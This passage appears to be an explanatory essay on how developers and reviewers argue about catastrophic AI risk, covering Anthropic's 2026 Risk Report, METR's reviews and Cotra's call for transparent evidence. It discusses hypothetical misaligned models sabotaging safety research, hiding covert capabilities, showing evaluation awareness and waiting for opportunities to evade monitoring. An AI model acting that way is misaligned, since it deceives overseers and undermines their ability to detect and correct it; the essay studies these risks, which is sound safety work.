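A count of harmful outputs is less suited to catastrophes, where even one occurrence is too many. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues about such risks differently. One of them is that a misaligned model (one that acts against its developers' intentions) might use its access inside an organization to tamper with systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic rated this risk "low" for its models as of July 15, 2026, up from "very low" in its previous report.

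The argument consists of eight claims, stated in terms such as "low" and "very unlikely" rather than in numbers like those in the certificate above. Anthropic argues that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. As evidence, it cites experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, and its alignment assessment, a set of tests for misaligned behaviour. For misalignment that appears only in particular situations, it argues that the expected harm is low and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage.

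Much of this depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get around oversight deliberately. The absence of observed sabotage is good evidence only if sabotage would have been visible. If an assessor starts with a 10% belief that a model is dangerously misaligned, a clean result lowers that belief to about 1% when the tests would detect such misalignment 90% of the time, but only to about 9% when they would detect it 10% of the time. The limitations Anthropic lists for its assessment include stronger covert capabilities than expected, evaluation awareness, and sudden changes as models grow.

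METR published its assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in October. In it, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

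These judgements are compatible, because a model can be misaligned and still lack the skill to do catastrophic damage. But an argument based on limited capability fails as models improve. If the next model is much more capable, the developer needs new evidence that it is aligned or that the safeguards would stop it. Jurkovic and colleagues found this part of the case weakest.

Their review was "relatively lightweight" and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions during the publication process. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

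In an earlier review in March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", although it found several supporting claims weak. It would have been less confident if the model hadn't been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Such a record alone is weak evidence about rare catastrophes. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives only about a 9% chance of another year without a failure after five weeks without one. The record is more informative if smaller incidents would normally come before a catastrophe, which seems plausible for clumsy sabotage and less so for a model that waits for a good opportunity.

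METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), which concerns the risks of AI systems taking over research and development. It received extensive non-public data as well as the private version of the report. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

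Civil aviation has a numerical target for catastrophic failures, so a test can fall short of it by a known amount. It is harder to say what evidence would refute a rating of "low". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are too imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly. She wants outside investigators to produce more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as possible so that readers can judge it. Readers of the October review can't do this for Anthropic's monitoring, because the public report omits the examples that lowered METR's opinion of that monitoring.
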